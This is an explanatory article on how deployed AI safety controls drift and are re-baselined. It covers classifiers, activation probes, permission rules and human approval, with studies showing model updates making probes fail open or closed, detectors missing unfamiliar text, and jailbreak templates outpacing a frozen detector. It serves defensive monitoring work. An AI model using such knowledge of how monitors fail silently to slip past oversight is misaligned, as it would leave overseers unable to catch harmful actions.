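# Drift of safety controls in deployed AI systems and how a control is re-baselined

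## What a safety control is and what it means for one to drift

Companies that deploy an AI system usually place safety controls around it. A safety control is a component, rule or human step meant to prevent or catch harmful behaviour by the system. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training techniques are not robust enough on their own.

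Control drift is a change over time in what a safety control catches or blocks, away from the behaviour that was tested and approved before deployment. A control can drift even if nobody edits it or switches it off, because its behaviour depends on the model it monitors, the traffic it receives, the settings around it and the people who operate it. To re-baseline a drifted control, a team repairs or re-tests it, checks the new measurements against a fixed standard, and records them as the new point of comparison.

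### Four examples of controls

A prompt classifier is a separate model that reads what a user writes and scores how likely it is to be harmful. Anthropic's version now also reads the assistant's replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a first stage that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

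A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a language model's internal states. The model already computes those states when it processes a prompt, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár, Engels and their co-authors at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings contributed to probes that now run in Gemini, Google's language model.

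Tool-permission rules govern agents, which are AI systems that run commands and edit files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent may read files without asking, since reading changes nothing, and users can add rules that always allow a particular kind of command. Such a rule produces no score, because a command either matches it or does not.

The last example is a human approval step, in which the agent stops and a person clicks yes or no. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor insert one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. The testers were not working on their own code, and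 Anthropic was making the case for an automatic replacement, so the result may overstate the replacement's advantage.

### Measuring a control

A control that sorts items into harmful and harmless can wrongly judge an item "safe" and miss a violation, or wrongly judge it "unsafe" and block something harmless (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026, *Regime-Conditional Verification*). Each kind of error needs its own measure. Recall is the share of harmful items that the control catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags or blocks.

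Most automated controls give each item a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. A control's operating point is its recall and false-positive rate at the threshold it actually uses. Controls without a score also have an operating point. The testers in the approval study, for example, had a recall of 13.6%.

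Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval clicks with a classifier, shows the trade-off between false positives and missed dangerous actions. Its fast first stage leans towards blocking. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 8.5% for that stage on 10,000 real actions, and the stage missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags, which lowers the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raises the share of missed actions to 17%. The miss rates are based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true values could be well above or below them.

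Researchers often report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which limits its use for a deployed control. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, explain that shifting every score by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged but can still move harmless prompts across the threshold. In their preprint on publicly available models, one update raised a probe's false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12% although the AUROC barely changed.

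### A worked example

A hypothetical assistant receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, 1,000 of them harmful. Its prompt classifier has a recall of 74% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it catches 740 harmful prompts, misses 260, and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 7% of the flagged prompts are harmful, which is normal when harmful prompts are this rare.

Overall accuracy would be a poor standard here. The classifier gives 10,250 wrong verdicts a day, so it is right just under 99% of the time. A classifier that let everything through would give only 1,000 wrong verdicts a day and be right 99.9% of the time.

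To see how drift changes the counts, suppose the scores of harmless and harmful prompts follow two bell curves of the same width. For the rates above to hold, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve, and the centre of the harmful curve must be 0.64 standard deviations above the threshold. The AUROC is then about 0.98. Now suppose some change raises or lowers every score by half a standard deviation while the threshold stays the same.

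| State of the classifier | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As approved | 74% | 1% | 740 | 260 | 9,990 | 0.98 |
| All scores higher (fails closed) | 87% | 3.4% | about 870 | about 130 | about 34,000 | 0.98 |
| All scores lower (fails open) | 56% | 0.24% | about 560 | about 440 | about 2,400 | 0.98 |

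A control fails closed when it drifts towards blocking more than its owners intended, and fails open when it drifts towards letting more through. The upward shift stops 130 more harmful prompts a day but also causes some 24,000 more false alarms, and users will complain. The downward shift lets 180 more harmful prompts through, but it can look like an improvement from inside the company because complaints fall and the share of flagged prompts that reviewers find harmful rises from 7% to 19%. Reviewers read only flagged prompts, so nobody sees the 440 harmful ones that passed.

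Real changes are rarely this simple. Some shift only the scores of harmful prompts, so recall falls while the false-positive rate stays at 1%.

Whether drift matters depends on the requirement, the fixed standard the control must meet. Suppose the company requires a recall of at least 70% and a false-positive rate of at most 2%. Both rows of drift in the table break that requirement. The baseline is the control's measured behaviour at approval, here 74% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, recorded with the versions, settings and test data that produced those numbers. If recall slips from 74% to 72%, the control has drifted from its baseline but still meets its requirement. A team that compared each new measurement only with the previous baseline could accept a two-point loss at every review and never notice that the control had become useless.

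### Where the terms come from

"Control drift" is a term used in security and governance. NHIMG's *Control Drift*, a glossary entry from a publisher that covers the accounts and keys software uses to log in to other software, describes a control that still exists on paper but no longer behaves consistently in live operation. In one of its examples, passwords for automated accounts must change regularly, but an old application cannot handle the change and gets an exception that becomes permanent. The entry notes that definitions vary across vendors, and it refers readers to a general cybersecurity framework because no dedicated standard exists. It focuses on controls that weaken or are enforced unevenly, but a classifier that starts to block too much has also drifted.

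Practitioners have older names for related problems. ISACA's *Environmental Drift Yields Cybersecurity Ineffectiveness* describes security tools that slip from a known good state after someone outside the security team makes a change without telling anyone. *Configuration Drift*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, covers the growing gap between a system's declared and actual settings, which often builds up through individually legitimate changes. Either problem may cause a safety control to drift.

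The term "re-baselining" also comes from practice. NHIMG's *What should teams do when AI agent baselines keep drifting?* advises teams to re-baseline as part of normal operations and, where safety is at stake, to document the step and keep the evidence. It adds that no universal standard sets how much drift is acceptable. The baseline it describes is mainly that of the agent, meaning its approved tools, data sources and instructions. Secure Controls Framework's *Behavioral Drift Detection*, an entry in a catalogue of security controls, likewise asks organisations to watch for agents that deviate from their baselines. Neither text explains how to re-baseline a classifier that guards the agent.

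Researchers have no settled definition either. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) refers to monitor staleness, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) refers to embedding drift (an embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a text), and Shire and Kim refer to operating-point failure. Each term fits one mechanism in one kind of control. Rao, Keller and colleagues wrote *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) for the US standards agency NIST, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. They found that common terminology for monitoring deployed AI was still "nascent". The gaps they list include how to establish performance baselines and the thresholds at which a deviation should trigger action.

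### Problems that resemble control drift

Control drift is separate from a change in the model's own quality, because an assistant can give worse answers while every control around it performs as approved, or better answers while a control fails. Using simulated drift, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* argues that training a model to behave better can also make classifiers that read its embeddings less reliable. Measuring answer quality therefore doesn't show whether the controls still work. NHIMG makes the same distinction and says security teams should ask whether the controls still reflect the system that is running.

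Some failures of a control are present from the start and are not drift. Sandoval and Topcu distinguish a classifier whose verdicts degrade as traffic changes from one whose built-in policy never matched the deployer's. They tested three off-the-shelf classifiers on a rule that counts an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful yet. Two of the three had not been trained on that rule, and on one dataset their recall for it was about twelve points lower than for the rules they had learned. A company that installed either of these two and discovered the gap a year later might blame drift, though the gap had existed since the first day. The company could tell the difference only if it had a baseline from an original test that covered the rule.

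A control can also work as designed against a threat that has since changed. Dhivya Balasubramanian, a security practitioner writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, calls this intent drift, meaning that an organisation's reason for building a control gradually stops matching the threats the organisation faces. Her example is the 2022 breach of Uber. An attacker with a contractor's stolen credentials sent the contractor repeated login confirmation requests until the contractor grew tired and approved one. The login system worked as intended, but its designers' assumption that an approved request proves a legitimate login was out of date.

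Balasubramanian proposes a short review before anyone automates a control. The team asks why the control exists, whether that reason still holds, and what changes once the process runs without a person in it. This is her own opinion, supported by one case and no measurements. It is still useful to distinguish a control that no longer meets its requirement from a requirement that is out of date, because the remedies differ. Uber's login control would presumably have passed its original acceptance test on the day of the breach, so the requirement needed rewriting, and re-baselining against the old one would have changed nothing.

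A classifier's requirement also determines what counts as drift. If the classifier is required to catch 70% of harmful prompts, and attackers find a disguise that lowers recall to 56%, the control has drifted. If the requirement covers only weapons and attackers switch to fraud, that switch is not itself drift, because the classifier can still meet its requirement while missing the fraud.

### Three ways in which traffic shifts

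Statisticians distinguish three changes in the data that a classifier receives. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input doesn't, as when users start pasting whole documents into a box that used to receive single questions. In label shift, the share of harmful items changes but harmful and harmless items each look the same as before, as when a hostile campaign raises the number of harmful prompts from 1,000 to 3,000 a day. In concept drift, the correct label for the same input changes, as when an innocent nickname becomes code for a drug and messages offering it now count as drug sales.

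Label shift, concept drift and covariate shift affect the example classifier differently. Under the label shift, with total traffic still at 1,000,000, it catches 2,220 harmful prompts and misses 780. Three times as much harm gets through, but the control has not drifted, because recall is still 74% and the false-positive rate is still 1%. Under concept drift, suppose that 200 prompts a day become harmful in this way and that all of them score below the threshold. The classifier now catches 740 of 1,200 harmful prompts, so recall falls to 62%, although the scores and the number of flags have not changed. Sandoval and Topcu warn that harm a classifier misses appears as passed traffic and leaves the count of blocked items unchanged. Covariate shift can change recall or the false-positive rate. Kramár and his co-authors found that probes trained on short prompts generalise poorly to long ones.

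A model update causes a covariate shift for a probe even when users type the same prompts and the correct labels stay the same. The probe reads the model's internal states, and the updated model produces different states for the same words. A team that monitors only the text of the prompts cannot detect this shift.

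## How a model update moves a control

A developer fits a probe to one version of a language model, and the fit may not carry over to the next. At each layer, the model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, which has 4,096 entries in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. To build a probe, the developer runs labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the model, collects the lists from one layer and fits one weight per entry. A prompt's score is the weighted sum of its entries plus a constant. The developer then sets a threshold for the score. Researchers call the probe frozen because the developer changes nothing after that.

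When an update changes the entries for a prompt, the frozen weights can turn them into a different score. The list of entries is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the weights define a direction in that space, and the score changes only when the point moves along that direction. An update can therefore move every prompt's point a long way at right angles to that direction without changing any score, even though a much smaller movement along it would change them all.

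Engineers may update a model by quantizing it, fine-tuning it, or replacing it with a new release. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory to run. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, needs less memory than training the whole model because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantized model.

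### How often updates spoil a probe's ranking

Evan Duan of the University of Michigan compared these kinds of update in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, a preprint on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan trained probes for four tasks. Three of them are detecting harmful prompts, detecting personal information, and separating high-stakes from low-stakes situations in synthetic text. The fourth, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, is separating dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

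Each probe read one of six layers at the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or part of one), and Duan trained it five times on different subsamples. With twelve updates, this would have made 2,880 combinations, or cells, but Gemma had no public version for three of the quantization methods, which left 2,520. Before the full run, Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 and an operational failure as an AUROC below 0.70 after the update.

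| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantization, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 by family | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, adapter merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The task mattered almost as much as the update. Big drops occurred in 57% of the privacy cells, 36% of the harmfulness cells, 21% of the high-stakes cells and 8% of the refusal-compliance cells. These shares understate the effect of fine-tuning because they include the quantization cells, which rarely had big drops and produced only 16 in total. Fine-tuning cells made up 420 of the 630 privacy cells and accounted for at least 344 of the 360 big drops in privacy probes, a rate of 82% or more.

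Duan suggests two reasons why the privacy probes did so badly. First, they are meant to detect a fine detail of the text, which training may displace more easily than a broad property such as harmfulness. Second, two of the seven fine-tuning conditions taught the model to rewrite text that contained personal information, so the training probably altered the states that the probes read. The second reason cannot fully explain the result, because safety training left the refusal-compliance probes comparatively stable.

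The 2,520 cells are not all independent. The merged adapters failed in almost exactly the same cells as the separate ones, so the 1,680 fine-tuning cells provide evidence from only eight training runs, four for each model. The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to hold despite this, but the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

AUROC can also understate the loss at the strict settings that deployed controls use. The harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC, but their recall at a false-positive rate of 1% fell by a median of ten percentage points.

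A frozen probe could fail because the update erased the information it needs, or because the information moved. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In those cells, the updated model still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, but along a different direction. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a less complete recovery. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks lowered a frozen probe's performance from 0.864 to 0.714, and a probe refitted at each stage still fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. That probe measured the model's representation of its context, which may behave differently from its representation of harmfulness.

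### What happens at the threshold

The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so Shire and Kim froze the threshold along with the probe and measured both error rates before and after an update. They tested 16 updates between public checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with up to 9 billion parameters. They ran two of the updates on two datasets each and the rest on one, for a total of 18 update-dataset pairs.

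For each cell, Shire and Kim trained probes on the model from before the update, using prompts that were half harmful and half harmless. They averaged the model's internal states over each prompt's tokens and chose the layer that best separated the two classes. They set the threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. In the first phase of the study, that set held 1,000 prompts, so the threshold sat near the tenth-highest score and a few odd prompts could move it. To average out this effect, they redrew the split 1,000 times, changing which harmless prompts set the threshold and which tested it. In the second phase, they used 5,000 prompts to set the threshold.

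They counted a probe as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubled, and as failing open if the rate fell to half or less. In the first phase, eight of the nine cells failed closed. In the second, two failed closed, one failed open and six stayed within the limits. AUROC moved by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells. The table shows eight of these cells. SFT (supervised fine-tuning, on example answers) and DPO (training on preferences between answers) are successive steps in turning a base model into an assistant.

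| Update | Phase | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to assistant | 1 | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to assistant | 1 | 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 1 | 3.2 | 0.420 → 0.570 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to assistant | 1 | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
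| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 2 | 5.9 | 0.710 → 0.898 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | 2 | 1.05 | 0.829 → 0.837 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Tulu-3-8B, SFT to DPO | 2 | 0.78 | 0.825 → 0.778 | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B assistant, v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.055 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first row shows the rise from 1.01% to 15.12% described earlier. The factor of 17.4 is an average of the ratios in each split, so it differs from the ratio of the averages. Recall doubled at the same time. Recall rose in all ten cells that failed closed, so the harm came from the extra false alarms. At one middle layer, the Mistral probe went from flagging 5% to flagging 48% of a set of 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

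The last row shows the more dangerous failure. After the update, the probe caught 36.5% of harmful prompts, down from 73.8%, while false alarms almost vanished. That release also changed two settings that govern how the model handles word positions and long texts, and Shire and Kim did not separate the effect of these settings from that of the new weights. One case cannot show how often updates make a control fail open.

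Several choices in the study affect these counts. Shire and Kim fixed the factor of two after seeing the first scores, and wrote the classification of the 18 cells after seeing all of them. Four of the ten cells that failed closed are borderline, because the range of their ratios across the redrawn splits includes 2. Another test checks whether the frozen threshold misses its 1% target by more after the update than before. In the first phase, only two of the seven updates on the main dataset, Mistral and Gemma-2, meet this criterion. At a 5% target, where sampling noise is smaller, six of the seven do.

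The two phases are not comparable either. In the first phase, every update starts from a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, and the probe reads the raw prompt. In the second phase, almost all the models are assistants, and they receive each prompt inside a chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking. The lower count in the second phase might therefore come from the kind of update or from the prompt format. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous concurrent study that supports the first explanation. In that study, updates moved a threshold less when the model had already been trained as an assistant.

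The direction of failure can also depend on where the probe reads. Shire and Kim repeated the second phase using the internal states at the last position of the templated prompt, and chose the layer again. This time three updates made the probe fail open, and none made it fail closed.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one Mistral model to see which training data disrupts the probe. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training set. Longer training did not make things worse. At the layer they examined, both kinds of training moved harmless prompts almost at right angles to the probe's arrow, but the movement under safety training was longer and slightly less perpendicular. Multiplying the lengths by the cosines they report gives a movement along the arrow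 of about 2.1 units for safety training and 0.04 for Alpaca. They interpret this as safety training pushing harmless prompts towards the side that the probe associates with harm. They trained only once on each dataset, so another run might give different sizes.

The two studies seem to disagree about how much an update lowers AUROC. Duan's LoRA updates lowered it by a median of 0.037, and Shire and Kim's nine fine-tunes lowered it by about 0.009. Shire and Kim cannot explain the gap because the models, tasks and training data all differ. They also report results at one well-chosen layer, while Duan pools results from six. At other layers, some of Shire and Kim's probes lost up to 0.11 in AUROC.

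The position that the probe reads may also contribute. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined properties such as a text's authorship. It found that post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) left the states at the text's own positions essentially unchanged, but that probes from before post-training worked only partly at the position where the model forms its answer. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, which is at or next to that position, whereas Shire and Kim averaged over the whole text.

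### How a shift and a stretch change the error rates

In the previous section's example, the harmless scores followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.326 flagged 1% of them. The update then shifted every score by the same amount. An update can also spread the scores out. If it moves the mean to 0.5 and raises the standard deviation to 1.2, the same threshold is only (2.326 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the mean, and it flags 6.4% of harmless scores.

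If the update shifts and stretches the harmful prompts' scores in the same way, the example's recall of 74% rises too.

| Change to every score | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 74% | 0.98 |
| Shift of 0.5 | 3.4% | 87% | 0.98 |
| Stretch by 1.2 | 2.6% | 85% | 0.98 |
| Stretch by 1.2, then shift of 0.5 | 6.4% | 93% | 0.98 |

With 999,000 harmless prompts a day, the last row means about 64,000 false alarms instead of 9,990.

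The AUROC stays the same because the update preserves the order of every pair of harmful and harmless prompts. Let *h* and *b* be the scores of a random harmful and a random harmless prompt, and suppose the update turns every score *s* into *a* + *c* × *s*, with *c* greater than zero. The harmful prompt still scores higher exactly when *a* + *c* × *h* is greater than *a* + *c* × *b*. Subtracting *a* and dividing by *c* reduces this to *h* greater than *b*, the same condition as before the update. This argument applies only when *a* and *c* are the same for all prompts. If an update moves harmful and harmless scores differently, some pairs may swap order and the AUROC may change.

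Such an update in effect moves the threshold. Leaving it at 2.326 after the shift and stretch has the same result as lowering it to 1.52 on the old scale. Most of the failure in the Mistral assistant came from the opposite effect, a higher threshold. On a bell curve, a drop in the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.055% is equivalent to raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.26. A probe that had caught 74% of harmful prompts would then catch about 38%, close to the 36.5% that Shire and Kim measured.

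They tested this account with what they call a two-moment model, the moments being the mean and the standard deviation. The model takes each harmless prompt's score from before the update and moves it to match the new mean and standard deviation:

new score = new mean + (old score − old mean) × (new standard deviation / old standard deviation)

The calculation then counts how many of these scores reach the frozen threshold. It keeps the shape of the old score distribution, so it does not assume a bell curve.

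Shire and Kim registered their predictions for the second phase in their own repository before any of its evaluation scores existed. The predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 cells, which covered several layers of the nine updates. That figure somewhat overstates the model's skill, because the rate hardly moved in 41 of the cells, and a rule that always predicted no change would have reached 65%. In the 22 cells where the rate did move, the two-moment model was within a factor of 1.5 in 17, while a version that used only the shift was that close in 9.

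The stretch mattered even more in the first phase. Of the 120 cells that moved, the full model was close in 103 and the shift alone in 32. In that phase, the model had already been exposed to the data it was explaining. In both phases, it used the mean and standard deviation of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it was meant to reproduce, so it can explain a change afterward but cannot forecast one.

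### The claim that one degree of drift is enough

Sahoo and colleagues give a far more alarming account in the workshop paper *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a toxicity classifier on two Qwen models' embeddings of online comments, and it achieved an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90. They then disturbed the embeddings artificially, without updating either model. According to their abstract, a disturbance of 0.02, which they equate with a turn of about 1°, reduced the classifier to chance performance. They conclude that developers must retrain such classifiers at every model update.

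The size of the noise in the paper's main simulation needs checking. The simulation scales each embedding to length 1 and adds random noise. Noise with a total length of 0.02 would turn the embedding by about 1°. However, the paper's formula draws noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 separately for each coordinate, and one of the embeddings has 896 coordinates, so the total length is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. Random noise in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about arctan(0.6), or 31°. A turn of 1° would need a standard deviation of only about 0.0006 per coordinate.

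The appendix suggests the larger angle. Sahoo and colleagues explain the collapse by estimating a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 / (896 × 0.02²) = 2.79, where 896 × 0.02² is the squared length of the noise if it is drawn per coordinate. But this ratio does not explain a collapse. With a signal of 1 and noise whose standard deviation is 0.6, the noise reverses the classifier's verdict about 5% of the time, whereas a classifier at chance is wrong half the time. Their results also look less dramatic if the noise is per coordinate, because noise of 0.01 then turns the embeddings by about 17°, and the AUROC fell by less than 5% at that level.

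Another of their results does not fit the printed formulas. One kind of simulated drift adds the same vector to every embedding. For a linear classifier, this shifts all scores by nearly the same amount, so the AUROC should barely change, but they report that it falls to roughly chance for every kind of drift at its maximum. They caution that real updates may cause different drift, and they list the size of real drift as an open question.

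In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's assistant version and a distilled model, which had learned from reasoning texts written by a stronger model. For a given prompt, the distilled model's internal states had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with the base model's, or an angle of about 16° to 38°. Across all eight successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°. AUROC on the main test set changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

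Real updates turned the states by about as much as the simulated noise did, but the probes still ranked the texts almost as well as before. This is probably because random noise differs from text to text and scrambles their order, while an update applies the same new computation to every text and moves similar texts in similar ways. Part of the movement is also at right angles to the probe's direction, so it doesn't change the probe's score. Tsatsos calculated that a turn of 30° should leave a probe with 87% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts. On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept between 88% and 98%, in each case more than expected from the angle of the turn.

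A turn of 1° occurs in practice. Tsatsos found that some reinforcement learning checkpoints had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with their base models, an angle of about 1° or less. Tsatsos left them out of the study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe survives change.

Tsatsos used only 450 training prompts, one distillation recipe and two families of base model, and judged success by AUROC. The operating point still moved, because at their default threshold the probes flagged 38–68% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the distilled models, up from 29–42% on the base models. The false-positive rate can also rise when a model's internal states barely change. Shire and Kim found that it tripled between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, although the two models' internal states scored at least 0.993 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

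Sahoo and colleagues offer weak evidence for their other claim, that training a model as an assistant makes harmful text harder to separate from harmless text. They compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with an assistant of 4 billion, so size could explain the difference. In all eight cases in Tsatsos's study, probes trained on the successors separated safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than the original probes had on the base models.

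### Refusals and controls that read text

This mechanism does not affect a classifier that reads only the user's prompt, because the same prompt gets the same score before and after the update. The system as a whole can still become less safe, because it also relies on the model to refuse harmful prompts that the classifier misses. The classifier in the example misses 260 harmful prompts a day. If the model refuses 90% of those, it answers 26. If an update lowers the refusal rate to 70%, the model answers 78, three times as many, although the classifier's recall is still 74%.

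Training can change a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on harmless data such as Alpaca can weaken a model's safety training, as Shire and Kim recount. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), as summarised by Tsatsos, found that the post-training method affects how a model computes a refusal, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism. Two releases that refuse the same requests may therefore respond differently to the next round of training.

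A working probe is not evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous 2026 study of compressed models in which a harm probe could keep its AUROC after compression, with no assurance that the model still refused. Similarly, the low failure rate of Duan's refusal-compliance probes does not show that the updated models still refused, because the probes' labels mark whether a request is dangerous and Duan did not measure refusals.

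An update can affect a classifier that reads the model's replies, even though the classifier's weights do not refer to the model's internal states, because the model writes the classifier's input. A successor that reasons at length before it answers may produce longer texts than the classifier's developers tested, and the length alone can change the classifier's recall. A permission rule that matches the wording of an agent's commands has a similar weakness, because an updated agent may write a different command for the same action. An update can also change how much of its reasoning a model writes out before answering, and therefore how much a chain-of-thought monitor can read.

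## How traffic, settings and human review move a control

A control can drift even when the model it protects stays the same. Users submit new kinds of text, attackers change their methods, suppliers update the classifiers they sell, and the people who approve an agent's actions may stop reading them closely.

In some well-documented cases, however, the control had never worked in the setting where it failed. A team can often repair a control by undoing the change that broke it, but in these cases the team has no earlier working state to restore.

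### A self-harm detector on unfamiliar text

*Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a classifier trained to detect text about self-harm. The training data came from two Reddit forums, one for people with suicidal thoughts and one for teenagers' everyday conversation. On posts held back from training, the classifier had 96% recall and a 1.8% false-positive rate.

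They then ran it on 20,000 items from internal logs of language-model use, which contained both prompts and replies. Five annotators labelled the logs independently, and Zhang and Ren kept only the items on which all five agreed. The counts below are based on 89 of the 20,000 items concerning self-harm, a figure calculated from the published percentages. The last two rows show detectors they retrained with examples from the logs.

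| Detector and test data | Recall | False-positive rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Correct flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, on Reddit posts | 96.0% | 1.77% | – | – | – | 98% |
| Original, on logs | 36.0% | 0.37% | 32 | 57 | 74 | 30% |
| Retrained with three classes, on logs | 93.3% | 0.09% | 83 | 6 | 18 | 82% |
| Retrained with two classes, on logs | 95.5% | 0.14% | 85 | 4 | 28 | 75% |

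Zhang and Ren's abstract describes such detectors as almost unusable because they refuse too many harmless requests. On the logs, however, the detector they measured failed open, which is more dangerous. It missed 57 of the 89 self-harm items, while its false-positive rate fell to about a fifth of its earlier value. Overall accuracy masked this failure because it rose from 97.2% to 99.4%.

Most of the flags were false alarms because self-harm was rare in the logs. About half of the Reddit posts concerned self-harm, compared with fewer than one in 200 log items. Even with its Reddit error rates, the detector would have raised about 350 false alarms on the logs, and only about 20% of its flags would have been correct. Rarity does not explain why the detector missed some of the self-harm.

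Zhang and Ren proposed two explanations: language models write differently from people, and users discuss far more topics with a model than the two forums cover. To test the effect of style, they had a paraphrasing model rewrite the Reddit test posts. Recall fell from 96% to 70%, while the false-positive rate barely changed. They report that more than 98% of the rewritten posts scored as close in meaning to the originals. But in one of their printed examples, the rewrite left out several sentences, including the writer's statement of feeling alone, so some of the lost recall may come from missing content.

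To cover more topics, Zhang and Ren ran the original detector over the logs, asked people to check what it flagged, and added the false alarms to the training data. One new detector treated the false alarms as a third, neutral class, and the other used them in place of the teenagers' posts. Both did far better on the logs, but the training examples and the test items came from the same source, so the result may not carry over to other traffic. The added examples were all harmless, which readily explains why false alarms fell, but Zhang and Ren do not explain why recall rose from 36% to more than 90%.

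The detector was wrong for these logs from the start, because its original test contained nothing like them. They call this "data drift", but it is not drift in the sense used here. The same mechanism could cause drift elsewhere. If a forum used the detector successfully on its members' posts and later let an AI assistant write replies, recall could fall without any change to the detector.

### Jailbreaks that change from month to month

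A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. Many consist of a reusable text, such as an instruction to play a character without rules, followed by a harmful request. As developers train models to resist the known texts, users share new ones, which a classifier trained on the old texts may miss.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small language model on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, which at 1,000 jailbreaks a day would be a rise from 2 misses to 55. Unlike the self-harm detector, this one worked on its first month of traffic and then got worse, so it had drifted and failed open.

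The harmless prompts came from real conversations, but Piet and colleagues simulated most of the attacks. They took 76 jailbreak texts from a website where users voted on them, and drew ten a day. Half of the draws favoured texts with many votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured texts that were gaining votes quickly, to imitate experienced users. They attached harmful requests from other datasets to the drawn texts. The simulated attackers never adapted to the detector, and popular texts recurred for months, so a determined attacker could probably cause faster drift.

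Piet and colleagues also tested a detector that retrains itself. Each week, it labels the new prompts, adds them to its training data and trains again. Starting from one month of human labels, it reached a recall of 99.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged detector. Retraining with human labels every week did no better.

This success depended on the detector being well trained at the start. If the detector misses a new jailbreak, it labels that prompt harmless and then trains on the wrong label. The table shows the results when Piet and colleagues began with only one week of human labels.

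| Human labels at the start | Retraining | Recall at 0.3% false positives | Recall at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month | None | 96.9% | 98.0% |
| One month | Weekly, own labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | None | 95.5% | 98.0% |
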